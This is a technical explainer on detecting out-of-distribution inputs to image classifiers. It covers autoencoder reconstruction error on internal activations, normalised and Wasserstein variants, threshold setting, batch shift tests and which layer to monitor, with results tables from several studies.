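Inputs close to zero can also have small reconstruction errors. When the copy is Γx + B, the length of the residual is at most ‖I − Γ‖·‖x‖ + ‖B‖, where I is the identity matrix, ‖x‖ is the input's norm, and ‖I − Γ‖ is the largest factor by which I − Γ can stretch a vector. If the offsets in B are small, halving the input's norm within the same region nearly halves this bound. Zhou divides the error by the norm for this reason.

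But a small norm does not explain every case. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on plain grey images of random brightness, many of which have large norms. The AUROC was 0.6%, so almost every grey image had a lower error than almost every photograph. A plain image contains little detail to reconstruct. Unfamiliar inputs that are less complex than the training data may have low errors, a tendency that the CMS Collaboration (2025) calls complexity bias in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*.

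Complexity bias is a particular concern with blur, a common form of covariate shift. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. After training on sharp photographs, it reconstructed the most strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the mean squared error it made on sharp ones. Its AUROC averaged 13.3% over seven blur tests. If blur also causes the monitored network to make mistakes, the warning score would fall as mistakes became more common.

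### Raising the error on generated inputs

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which raises the error on generated inputs during training, addresses all these failures in the same way. At each step, the gradient of the training loss is

∇L = (average of ∇ℓ(x) over training inputs − average of ∇ℓ(x′) over generated inputs) / T

where ℓ is the reconstruction error, ∇ now refers to changes in the autoencoder's weights, and T is the positive constant from the density formula. Following this gradient downhill lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on generated ones. The two averages cancel once the generated inputs have the same distribution as the training data.

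The method generates an input by starting from a latent code and changing it in small, slightly random steps towards codes whose decoded images have low error. It then decodes the result and adjusts the image in the same way. Starting on the decoder's surface lets the search reach points such as (100, 100). When the search started from training inputs instead, it rarely got far from them, and the average AUROC for a left-out digit was 67.9%, almost the same as for an ordinary autoencoder.

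With the better starting points, the improvement was large:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary autoencoder, AUROC | Normalised autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | The missing digit, average of ten tests | 67.7% | 95.5% |
| Nine digits | The digit 1 | 13.1% | 91.9% |
| All ten digits | Digits with one half erased | 52.3% | 99.9% |
| All ten digits | Halves of two different digits | 76.1% | 99.2% |
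| CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain grey images | 0.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 17.5% | 92.0% |

How well the method works still depends on the code length. With the digit 9 left out of training and a code of 32 numbers, it raised the AUROC from 52.5% to 92.6%, but with 4 numbers it lowered it from 74.8% to 55.0%. Training is also slow, because every generated input takes dozens of steps. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 500 seconds. Checking a new input takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder.

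### Knowing when to stop training

The CMS Collaboration, which runs a particle detector at the European laboratory CERN, found that normalised autoencoders can fail during training. The team wanted to detect a hypothetical kind of jet (a spray of particles) in which some of the particles are invisible. It also trained an ordinary autoencoder on simulated jets from known physics, each described by eight measurements. The AUROC rose early in training but then fell to about 50% as the error on familiar jets kept shrinking. Shortening the code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference.

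A normalised autoencoder did better at first, but its training was unstable. Its loss is the average error on training inputs minus the average error on generated inputs, so training can lower it without limit by increasing the error on generated inputs. Eventually both averages grew uncontrollably. The team then changed the loss to log cosh of the difference, which is smallest when the two averages are equal. This prevented the uncontrolled growth, but after about 4,000 epochs the area of low error spread beyond the training data and the AUROC began to fall. The problem could not be detected from the difference between the averages, which stayed near zero throughout.

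The team therefore compared the positions of the inputs as well as their errors. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the generated inputs would have to move to match the distribution of the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, the generated inputs are 0 and 5, and all four have the same error. The difference in average error is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

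In the experiment, this distance rose sharply when detection began to get worse, so the team could use it to decide when to stop training. Using the distance as the training loss made training stable, and the resulting detector matched or outperformed the earlier normalised versions. Retraining from different starting weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The method needed no examples of the hypothetical jets in training, and it worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input.

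Calculating the distance already took about 90% of the time for each training step with eight measurements per jet, and images would be much harder. The error in estimating the distance from n examples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of input values. At that rate, halving the error takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many examples for the jets and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many for a 784-pixel image. The CMS Collaboration suggests averaging distances between one-dimensional projections of the data, which avoids this growth.

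### Carving away unwanted directions

Yamaç and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the shape of the familiar data. Suppose some familiar inputs have the form (t, 0, 0) and the rest have the form (0, t, 0), so that they lie on two lines. A linear autoencoder that copies (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) exactly must also copy their sum, (3, 3, 0), which is on neither line. If it copies both lines exactly, it must copy every point in the plane that contains them. The team calls this plane the join of the lines and the resulting failure join blindness.

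If the code is too short, the autoencoder may keep only the directions that all familiar groups share, so familiar inputs have large errors too. A nonlinear autoencoder can in principle reconstruct only the points on the two lines, but ordinary training doesn't penalize it for also reconstructing other points on the plane.

The team's remedy, Dynamic Push and Pull, supplies that reason by adding disturbances to familiar inputs. If s is a familiar input, s̃ is the disturbed version and ŝ is the autoencoder's copy of s̃, the added loss is

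d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance and α is a positive constant. The first term pulls the copy towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second pushes it away from the disturbed input. Let s = (3, 0, 0), s̃ = (3, 1, 0) and α = 1. An autoencoder that returns s̃ unchanged has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, while one that returns s has a loss of zero.

Nested Manifold Carving repeats this process on the latent codes. The engineer trains the first autoencoder, freezes its weights, and then trains a second autoencoder to reproduce its codes, again from disturbed versions. In the test with 4, 5 and 7 as familiar digits, an 8 had a large error in the first autoencoder, which removed what made the 8 unusual. A 1 had a small error there but a large one in the second autoencoder, which often turned it into something like a 7.

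The full method raised the AUROC in this test from 86.6% to 92.9%. Lengthening the first code from 2 to 9 numbers accounted for 2.7 of those 6.3 points. The best version also hid parts of the input during training and limited how many code entries could be active. On CIFAR-10, with one class at a time treated as familiar, the method reached 71.7%, versus 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The team used some unfamiliar images to choose which stage of training to use, and an engineer may not have such images.

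The gains were much larger on damaged photographs. Over 16 tests, the average AUROC rose from 50.4% for an ordinary autoencoder to 94.1%, and Push and Pull alone reached 92.9%. Some of the test damage was familiar, because training had included artificial blur, noise, resizing and JPEG compression. But training had not included rain or underwater images, and the AUROC still rose from 44.0% to 95.8% on rain and from 29.5% to 98.5% on underwater images. The mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the training disturbances reach, so an engineer has to choose disturbances that resemble the changes that may occur in the monitored network's inputs.

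## How is the detector built on a network's internal representations?

An engineer can build the detector in six steps:

1. Freeze the monitored network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run its training data through it and record the activations of one layer.
3. Turn each recording into a vector of fixed length, with entries on comparable scales.
4. Train an autoencoder to copy these vectors.
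5. Measure the reconstruction errors on familiar inputs that neither network trained on.
6. Choose a threshold from those errors.

The monitored network already computes these activations when it runs, so the only extra computation is running a small autoencoder. Retraining the monitored network changes its activations, which leaves the autoencoder and threshold out of date.

### Why copy activations instead of pixels?

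An autoencoder that copies pixels has to reproduce everything in a photograph, including the grass around a dog. Zhou argues that this takes a larger latent space, which makes it harder to tell the codes of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder can instead be trained on the activations of the network's penultimate layer, which leave out most of the detail that does not help to separate the classes. The number of activations is the same whatever the size of the image, and an engineer can train on them without seeing the images, which helps if the images are private.

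Patra and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection*, point out that autoencoders trained on pixels for factory inspection tend to blur sharp edges and textures, so flawless products can have large reconstruction errors. Reconstructing a network's activations instead makes these false alarms less likely.

However, the autoencoder cannot detect a difference that the layer has discarded. If an airplane produces the same penultimate activations as a dog, no detector that uses only this layer can distinguish them. This matters less under covariate shift, because fog that leaves the penultimate activations of a dog photograph unchanged also leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

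### Which training examples to record

The simplest choice is to record the network's internal representations for the whole training set. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* for leaving out the examples the network gets wrong, because a detector of mistakes should not learn to treat those examples as safe. Two earlier detectors, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) and *Outside the Box* (2019), used only correctly classified examples.

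Guérin and colleagues tested leaving out the misclassified examples with the *Outside the Box* detector, which draws the smallest box around each class's activations and flags anything outside it. Over 54 tests, this raised the average share of mistakes the detector caught from 75% to 77%. The share of warnings that were correct stayed at 68% on average, although a paired test showed a small loss.

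Leaving misclassified examples out of the training data would probably help an autoencoder less than it helps a detector that uses boxes. A single stray example can greatly enlarge a box, but an autoencoder's loss is averaged over all its training examples, and the network in one of these tests misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, or about 0.25%. If the aim is only to flag unfamiliar inputs, the misclassified examples belong in the training data, because they are familiar.

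### Pooling and scaling

The penultimate layer of an image classifier usually produces one vector per image. Earlier layers often produce a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image, and a transformer produces one for each token, such as an image patch or a piece of a word. The engineer can pool these vectors into one, as *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) does with the activations of a frozen image generator. Pooling keeps the autoencoder small but can hide a local defect.

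The alternative is to reconstruct the vector at each position and map the errors. *FRE* (Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) does this with linear methods such as PCA, and Patra and Ben Taieb use the largest value on the map as the score for the whole image. Suppose a grid has 100 positions with an error of 1 each, and a scratch raises one of them to 20. The maximum rises from 1 to 20, while the average rises only to 1.19.

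A maximum also picks up chance fluctuations. If each position on a familiar image had an independent 1% chance of exceeding some level, 63% of familiar images would exceed it somewhere. The threshold therefore has to come from the maximum error on each held-out image.

Position-by-position copying can also miss familiar parts in the wrong arrangement, such as an extra item in a packed breakfast box. Patra and Ben Taieb added a second network that learns how the positions in an image relate to one another. On a dataset with both surface defects and wrong arrangements, their full system reached an AUROC of 84.1%, up from 72.9% for the earlier method they built on, though part of the gain came from a change to the training loss.

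Scaling matters because squared error mostly reflects the entries with the largest values. Patra and Ben Taieb subtract each entry's average over the training images and divide by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply after their last layer, instead rescales each input's vector using that vector's own mean and spread. Di Salvo and colleagues found that layer normalisation helped detectors based on distances between activations but hurt their own, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to the residual. Their method relies on directions in which familiar residuals barely vary, and layer normalisation makes the variances more even, so they recorded the activations before that step.

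### Choosing the autoencoder

The autoencoder can be small. Di Salvo and colleagues used one that compresses 384 activations to 192 numbers and then to a latent code of 128, with a decoder that also has two layers. Ndiour and colleagues avoid a nonlinear autoencoder, and their method runs quickly on an ordinary processor. In Di Salvo and colleagues' medical tests, a PCA detector had an average AUROC of 85.0%, compared with 81.6% for the autoencoder's plain reconstruction error. This is a good reason to try PCA before anything deeper.

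The length of the code is harder to choose without unfamiliar examples. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018), a study of particle collisions, does not tune the length on the signals it searches for. It starts instead from PCA, ranking directions by how much variance each explains, and also examines how the reconstruction loss changes with code length. But both criteria measure only how well the autoencoder copies familiar inputs, so neither can rule out that it copies unfamiliar ones just as well.

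A sparse autoencoder has a wide latent code but allows only a few entries to be active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained one on each of several layers of a frozen image classifier. Detection improved as they widened the code to about 1,024 entries, then changed little. It also improved as they allowed more entries to be active, up to about 448. Their score compares the latent code with the average code of the predicted class, so these settings may not suit a detector that uses reconstruction error.

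To the usual squared error, Patra and Ben Taieb add the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

loss = ‖z̃ − z‖² + λ(1 − cos(z̃, z))

Here z is the activation vector, z̃ is its copy and λ is a chosen weight. If z is (3, 4), the copy (6, 8) has a squared error of 25 and a cosine distance of 0, while the copy (4, 3) has a squared error of 2 and a cosine distance of 0.04. The cosine term was added because squared distances become less informative when vectors have many entries.

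### Zhou's design

Zhou's detector is meant to catch even unfamiliar inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs well. Zhou argues that reconstruction error is a valid warning if the input's latent code lies among the codes of familiar inputs and the decoder can turn any such code into a familiar input. When both conditions hold, the autoencoder turns an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, and the difference between the two is the error. When the code lies elsewhere, as with the point (100, 100), the error may be low.

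The score therefore needs two factors:

P(input familiar) = P(code familiar) × P(input familiar, given that the code is familiar)

Reconstruction error estimates only how well an input matches its code. To estimate how typical the code itself is, Zhou confines the codes of familiar inputs to a small, known region. But a code confined this tightly may hold too little information to reconstruct even familiar inputs. Reconstructing activations instead of images reduces this problem, and Zhou reduces it further by undoing the compression one layer at a time.

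The encoder's first layer multiplies the penultimate activations v by a matrix W to get one score per class, and its second layer applies the softmax function to get the latent code. W starts as a copy of the classifier's output weights, and Zhou trains it with the same classification loss. The code is therefore close to the classifier's probabilities, and its largest entry indicates how familiar the code is. Zhou divides the scores by 100 before the softmax because confident answers would otherwise all have probabilities very close to 1.

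One decoder recovers the class scores from the code, and another recovers the activations from the class scores. With s for the scores and p for the code, the probability becomes

P(v familiar) = P(p familiar) × P(s familiar | p familiar) × P(v familiar | s familiar)

Each decoder has to restore only what one layer removed. The softmax removes any constant added to all the scores, so (4, 1) and (14, 11) give the same probabilities. If familiar dogs score around (4, 1), the decoder returns scores close to (4, 1) in both cases, and an input with scores of (14, 11) gets a large error. Multiplying by W removes every change in the activations that leaves all class scores the same. This part of the activations has almost no effect on the classifier's answer, but the other decoder tests whether it looks normal for an input with those scores.

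Zhou divides both errors by the norm of the original vector, because classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for unfamiliar images. Suppose a familiar image has activations of norm 10 and a residual of length 1, and an unfamiliar one has activations of norm 3 and a residual of length 0.8. The familiar image has the larger error before division, but afterwards its error is 0.10 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.27.

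To turn an error into a probability, Zhou fits a normal distribution to the errors on held-out familiar images and calculates how often a familiar image would have a larger error. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) offers some support for using a normal distribution, since it found that reconstruction errors on features of CIFAR-10 images were close to normally distributed. However, multiplying several small probabilities makes many scores nearly zero. Zhou therefore multiplies the fitted standard deviation by eleven. An error three of the original standard deviations above the mean then counts as 0.39 instead of 0.001, so the result ranks inputs but is no longer a literal probability.

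### What Zhou found in 2022

Zhou tested the detector on classifiers of small photographs, with photographs from other collections as OOD inputs. For a Wide-ResNet trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, FPR95 ranged from 1.5% to 9.0% over five OOD sets. To see which parts of the design mattered, Zhou started from an earlier autoencoder that copies images and changed one part at a time. The table gives averages over the five sets, and each row keeps the changes above it:

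| Change to the detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: copies images, plain distance | 86.3% | 45.9% |
| Copies penultimate activations instead | 57.4% | 82.1% |
| Divides the error by the norm | 96.5% | 15.4% |
| Uses the softmax code and its largest entry | 97.2% | 13.0% |
| Decodes layer by layer (the full method) | 98.6% | 5.3% |

Reconstructing activations instead of pixels made the detector much worse until Zhou also divided by the norm. Following the six steps with a plain squared error could therefore produce a worse detector than reconstructing pixels. Decoding layer by layer improved the detector less, but it made the detector less sensitive to how tightly Zhou confined the code, which is useful because engineers can't tune that setting without unfamiliar examples. The full score also includes a form of softmax confidence, so its results do not measure reconstruction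 error alone.

The FPR95 of 0.2% highlighted in Zhou's abstract comes from a version that leaves out the added standard deviations. It is incompatible with the AUROC of 91.3% reported for the same test, because a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and only 0.2% of OOD inputs must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%. The mismatch may have arisen because many scores collapsed to exactly zero. The full method's FPR95 of 1.5% on that test is the safer figure.

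The results were weaker for another classifier, a DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 averaged 14.0%, about the same as the 13.7% of Generalized ODIN, an earlier method Zhou used for comparison. Zhou had also trained the classifiers without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to make their predictions on familiar images more confident. This raised the DenseNet's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 95.1% to 96.9% but lowered its classification accuracy from 77% to 72%. Making this change to a finished network requires retraining it.

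### Setting the threshold

Engineers commonly set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on held-out familiar inputs. With 2,000 held-out inputs, that is the 1,900th-smallest error. About 5% of later familiar inputs will then set off a false alarm, as long as they come from the same distribution. The true rate will usually lie between 4% and 6% with 2,000 held-out inputs, but with only 100 it could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

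The held-out inputs should be new to both the autoencoder and the monitored network, since either may behave differently on examples it was trained on. Zhou kept 2,000 photographs out of both networks' training. *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for the DataEval software library, instead sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training errors. Its autoencoder learns to copy the handwritten digits 0 to 7, and 7.3% of new images of those digits set off false alarms instead of the intended 5%. The detector caught only 27.4% of the unfamiliar digits 8 and 9, though its autoencoder copied pixels rather than internal representations and had trained for just three epochs.

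The percentile fixes the false-alarm rate. It doesn't fix the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, which depends on how unusual those inputs are, or the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. If it also catches 80 of the OOD inputs, only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile would cut the false alarms to 99. If the detector still caught 60 OOD inputs, 38% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 40 OOD inputs instead of 20.

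Seldon's *Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for another such detector, warns that a good threshold is often hard to find. It suggests inferring one from a mixed batch if the engineer knows roughly what share of the batch is normal. In its example, 99% of the inputs are normal, so the engineer would flag the 1% with the largest errors, which is 100 inputs. This method gives the right number of alarms but doesn't ensure that the flagged inputs are the abnormal ones.

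### Tuning the threshold on known threats

An engineer who has examples of some threats, such as foggy or blurred images, could use them to tune the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning on some threats helps against others. They used four kinds of detector, none of them an autoencoder, to flag wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. The tests covered six image classifiers and nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks.

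For each threat, the team tuned the threshold on familiar data alone, on familiar data plus the same threat, on familiar data plus the eight other threats, or on all of these together. They looked for the threshold with the highest g-mean, which is

√(share of wrong answers flagged × share of right answers accepted)

Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar data plus the threat the detector would later face, but an engineer can rarely know that threat in advance. When that threat was left out, tuning on familiar data alone gave better thresholds than adding other threats. In one case, a threshold tuned on familiar data alone caught 90.9% of the wrong answers, and 49.0% of its alarms were right. A threshold tuned with the other threats as well caught only 61.3%, and 56.8% of its alarms were right. Both thresholds used the same detector scores, with an AUROC of 84.8%, so a good AUROC does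 not guarantee a good threshold.

The team also compared these thresholds with the usual one, which accepts 95% of right answers. Even on familiar data alone, the thresholds tuned for g-mean caught more wrong answers and gave a better overall balance, but they also raised more false alarms. The tuning needs correct labels for the held-out data because it counts the network's mistakes on that data. The team first tuned for F1, which balances the share of mistakes caught against the share of alarms that are right, but the resulting threshold rejected every test input in 116 of 864 experiments.

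### Testing a batch for shift

A shift may be too slight to show in any single input but still be clear in the average error of many. Suppose the errors on familiar inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a slightly dirty camera lens raises the mean to 10.4. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the familiar errors, about 13.3, flags 5% of familiar inputs and 7.4% of inputs from the dirty camera, so a single alarm is almost no evidence that the lens is dirty.

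The average of 400 independent errors has a standard deviation of 2/√400, or 0.1, so the dirty lens moves the batch average by four standard deviations. A threshold that gives a false alarm on 5% of clean batches would catch about 99% of batches from the dirty camera.

The engineer can also use a two-sample test to compare the whole distribution of errors in a new batch with the distribution for held-out familiar inputs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the error value at which the share of inputs with smaller errors differs most between the two samples. It can detect errors that have become more spread out, even if their average is unchanged. It can also detect errors that have become too small, as happened with the blurred photographs in the work of Yamaç and colleagues, which a threshold for large errors would miss.

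Two-sample tests can compare quantities other than reconstruction error. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting shifts that varied in size and in the share of data affected. The best method used an already trained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then applied two-sample tests to those numbers. An engineer monitoring a classifier could therefore test its outputs directly, as well as the autoencoder's errors.

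A batch test can miss a few very unusual inputs. If 4 of 400 inputs have an error of 20 and the rest are familiar, the batch average rises by only about 0.1. That is one standard deviation of the average, which could easily be chance. The threshold for single inputs would flag all four. The two checks complement each other and can use the same errors.

Batch tests can also raise false alarms. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the average reconstruction error of 400 frames varies more than predicted by a calculation that treats them as independent. A harmless change in the mix of inputs can also move the average. If the autoencoder reconstructs dogs less accurately than cats, a week with more dogs will look like a shift, even if the classifier's accuracy on both is unchanged.

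## Which internal layer gives the best signal?

No single layer gives the best warning for every kind of unfamiliar input. Corruptions such as noise and fog usually stand out most in a network's early layers. New objects that resemble the known classes tend to stand out later, if they stand out at all. Very few researchers have compared reconstruction error layer by layer, and most of the evidence comes from other scores. Without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, an engineer is usually safer combining several layers than relying on one.

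### What early and late layers keep

The first layers of an image classifier respond to small patterns such as edges, colours and textures. Later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects. Training tunes the last layers to separate the known classes, so they tend to lose details that contribute little to this, such as grain, lighting and background.

In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attached a separate detector to each of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, to see which images each one caught. Detectors on the first layers were more sensitive to colours and textures, and those on the last layers to objects and scenes.

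A later layer cannot contain information about the input that the earlier layers lack. If the network computes the later activations as h₂ = f(h₁), then a detector that reads h₁ can compute any score s(h₂) as s(f(h₁)). An ideal detector would therefore gain nothing by reading a late layer. But an autoencoder trains only on familiar inputs and learns to copy whatever varies most among them. A late layer can help because the network has already removed much of the variation that hides a new object.

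The best layer can depend on what is unfamiliar about the input. Suppose a new object shifts the activations by 1 along some direction. In an early layer, changes in lighting and background may spread familiar inputs along that direction with a standard deviation of 5. The shift is then only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the autoencoder has probably learned to reconstruct variation in that direction anyway. If a late layer keeps the shift but reduces the other variation to a standard deviation of 0.25, the shift is four standard deviations. Camera noise may instead shift the early activations by four standard deviations and the late ones by almost nothing, because the network has learned to filter it out.

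Corruptions should be detectable in early layers. New classes should often be detectable only in later layers, since an unfamiliar animal, for example, has much the same edges and fur as familiar ones. But a new class with unusual colours or textures should already stand out in early layers, and a new class may not be detectable in the last layers if its distinguishing features never helped to separate the known classes.

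### Corruptions

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much a detector could gain from reading the right hidden layer. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and calculated a score called the energy at every layer:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

The aᵢ are the layer's activations, so large activations give a low energy. For each kind of OOD input, the two researchers then used the correct answers to pick the hidden layer with the highest AUROC. The table compares this hypothetical detector, which they call the best hidden layer, with the energy of the network's output scores. "Near" OOD images are closer in content to the familiar images than "far" ones. The last row averages the results for 19 corruptions.

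| OOD images | Output scores, AUROC | Best hidden layer, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, near | 87.6% | 90.3% |
| New classes, far | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The best hidden layer beat the output scores on all 19 corruptions. The AUROC rose from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changes in brightness. The smallest gain was for glass blur, from 85.8% to 88.5%. The first layers were among the good ones for detecting corruptions, while the best layers for detecting new classes were later in the network on average. This fits the prediction, but the best layer was chosen using the correct answers, which a detector in use would not have.

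In July 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Their detector, SAID, uses a sparse autoencoder on each of four layers. In the last layer, the codes of artificially corrupted photographs largely overlapped with those of clean ones. In two earlier layers, the corrupted photographs were easier to separate and formed groups by type of corruption.

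SAID compares an input's latent code at each layer with the predicted class's average code by cosine similarity, then averages the result over the layers. Its results show which layers contain a usable signal, but they may not apply to reconstruction error, which SAID does not use. An autoencoder could accurately reconstruct the activations of a corrupted photograph even when their code is unusual.

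### New classes at different depths

Some new classes are easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last ones. In Wang and colleagues' VGG-16 tests, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the last two detectors caught most of the OOD photographs of scenes and everyday objects, while the first seven caught most of the house numbers, textures and plain-colour images. The best single layer was the fifth for house numbers and the last for scenes.

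Detection quality also did not rise or fall steadily with depth. On a mixture of all five OOD collections, the AUROC was 89.6% at layer 3, 66.0% at layer 9 and 91.6% at layer 13. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it was 37.8% at layer 12 and 73.5% at layer 13. Choosing a layer by its approximate depth could therefore produce a poor detector.

Karmacharya and colleagues also found that the best layer depended on the type of OOD image. Four of their test collections separated best at these depths:

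| OOD collection | Type of shift | Where SAID separated it best |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | Covariate | Earlier layers |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions of known classes | Covariate | Last layer |
| Textures, close-ups of patterns | Semantic | Earlier layers |
| NINCO, photographs of new classes | Semantic | Last layer |

The best layer does not depend only on whether the correct label is among the known classes. Textures contains new classes but also unusual surface patterns, so its early signal is one of the expected exceptions. The late signal for ImageNet-R is harder to explain, because drawings also differ from photographs in texture. Perhaps the network often fails to recognise the drawn object, so the late code does not match the average code of the predicted class.

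For medical images too, the best layer depends on the content. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained to match medical images with text. For microscope images of tissue, which differ largely in fine texture, early layers detected OOD images best. For brain MRI scans, which have a regular anatomical structure, the middle layers were best.

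The result also depends on the network. Guglielmo and Masana repeated their analysis with three types of network and four familiar datasets. The best hidden layer beat the output scores in 10 of 12 tests on far OOD images but in only 6 of 12 on near ones. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer reached 79.4% on near OOD images, while the output scores reached 90.9%.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found even less benefit from single hidden layers. Most of the seven kinds of image network they examined gave their best results at or near the final layer. But they scored each layer by feeding its activations into the network's last processing step, which training had adapted only to the final layer. This mismatch may explain some of the early layers' weakness, and an autoencoder trained separately on each layer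 would avoid it.

### What the penultimate layer may lose

A late layer can miss a new class when training didn't require the network to learn the features that set that class apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tried to detect dogs by applying the Mahalanobis distance to its penultimate activations. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network hadn't been trained to distinguish cats from dogs and their activations overlapped heavily.

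The team then tested how well any detector could do with the penultimate layer of a network trained on all of ImageNet. For each combination of four networks and three OOD collections, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and OOD images, which gave it information that a normal detector lacks. The classifier still could not fully separate the two kinds of image on the harder collections. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on one of these collections was more than 5 points below perfect.

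Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for detectors that use these features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. But if a classifier trained on both kinds of image confuses them, an autoencoder trained only on familiar images is unlikely to do much better. The problem also applies to Zhou's detector, which uses only the penultimate layer.

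Some of the difference that the layer retains is hard to use. When the team restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed a particular OOD collection, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. Directions chosen for one collection worked worse on the others, so nobody could choose the best ones in advance. An autoencoder has a similar problem, because its latent code determines which directions it reconstructs and which it leaves in the residual.

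An earlier layer may still record the difference between a cat's face and a dog's, because the input has passed through fewer layers that could discard it. Reconstruction error is less certain to reveal that difference, because the autoencoder would also have to reconstruct fur colour, pose and background.

### Reconstruction error layer by layer

The studies discussed so far used confidence, energy, latent codes or boundaries around familiar data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) is a rare direct comparison of reconstruction error across layers. It measures the error at three or four layers in each of three classifiers, using PCA and kernel PCA instead of autoencoders. Kernel PCA first applies a nonlinear transformation, so it can follow a curved surface.

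Each table cell gives the AUROC for PCA, then for kernel PCA. The in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a dataset of house numbers.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Layer nearest the input | Middle layer or layers | Layer nearest the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.1 / 93.4 | 93.2 / 95.8, then 79.3 / 75.9 | 76.8 / 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 98.3 / 98.2 | 98.4 / 98.3, then 97.1 / 91.5 | 92.8 / 91.8 |
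| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 77.2 / 98.5 | 48.5 / 92.4 | 96.7 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 95.3 / 99.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 95.3 / 95.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 85.2 / 93.7 | 94.2 / 94.7 | 96.0 / 95.6 |
| House numbers | Scenes | 90.1 / 93.5 | 94.5 / 94.9 | 96.0 / 95.8 |

For the CIFAR-100 network, the two layers nearer the input were clearly better, especially at detecting house numbers. For the house-number network, the layer nearest the output was best. For the CIFAR-10 network, the best layer depended on the reconstruction method. PCA detected house numbers best near the output, while kernel PCA detected them best near the input. An early layer may therefore perform poorly because the reconstruction method is too simple, even if the layer contains a strong signal.

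PCA may have done so badly at the middle layer of the CIFAR-10 network because the activations there vary in so many directions. In the layer nearest the output, 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 512 activations. A PCA model that kept those 29 would leave 483 directions in which an unfamiliar input could produce an error. In the middle layer, reaching 99.5% took 239 of 256 directions, which would leave only 17, so PCA would reconstruct almost any input's activations accurately. The team tuned the share of variation that PCA kept, so the models behind the table may have kept different numbers of directions.

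Ndiour and colleagues found that the nonlinear method tended to help more in layers closer to the input, where the activations are probably less regular. PCA is still a sensible first choice for the penultimate layer, but a nonlinear autoencoder is more worth trying on an early layer.

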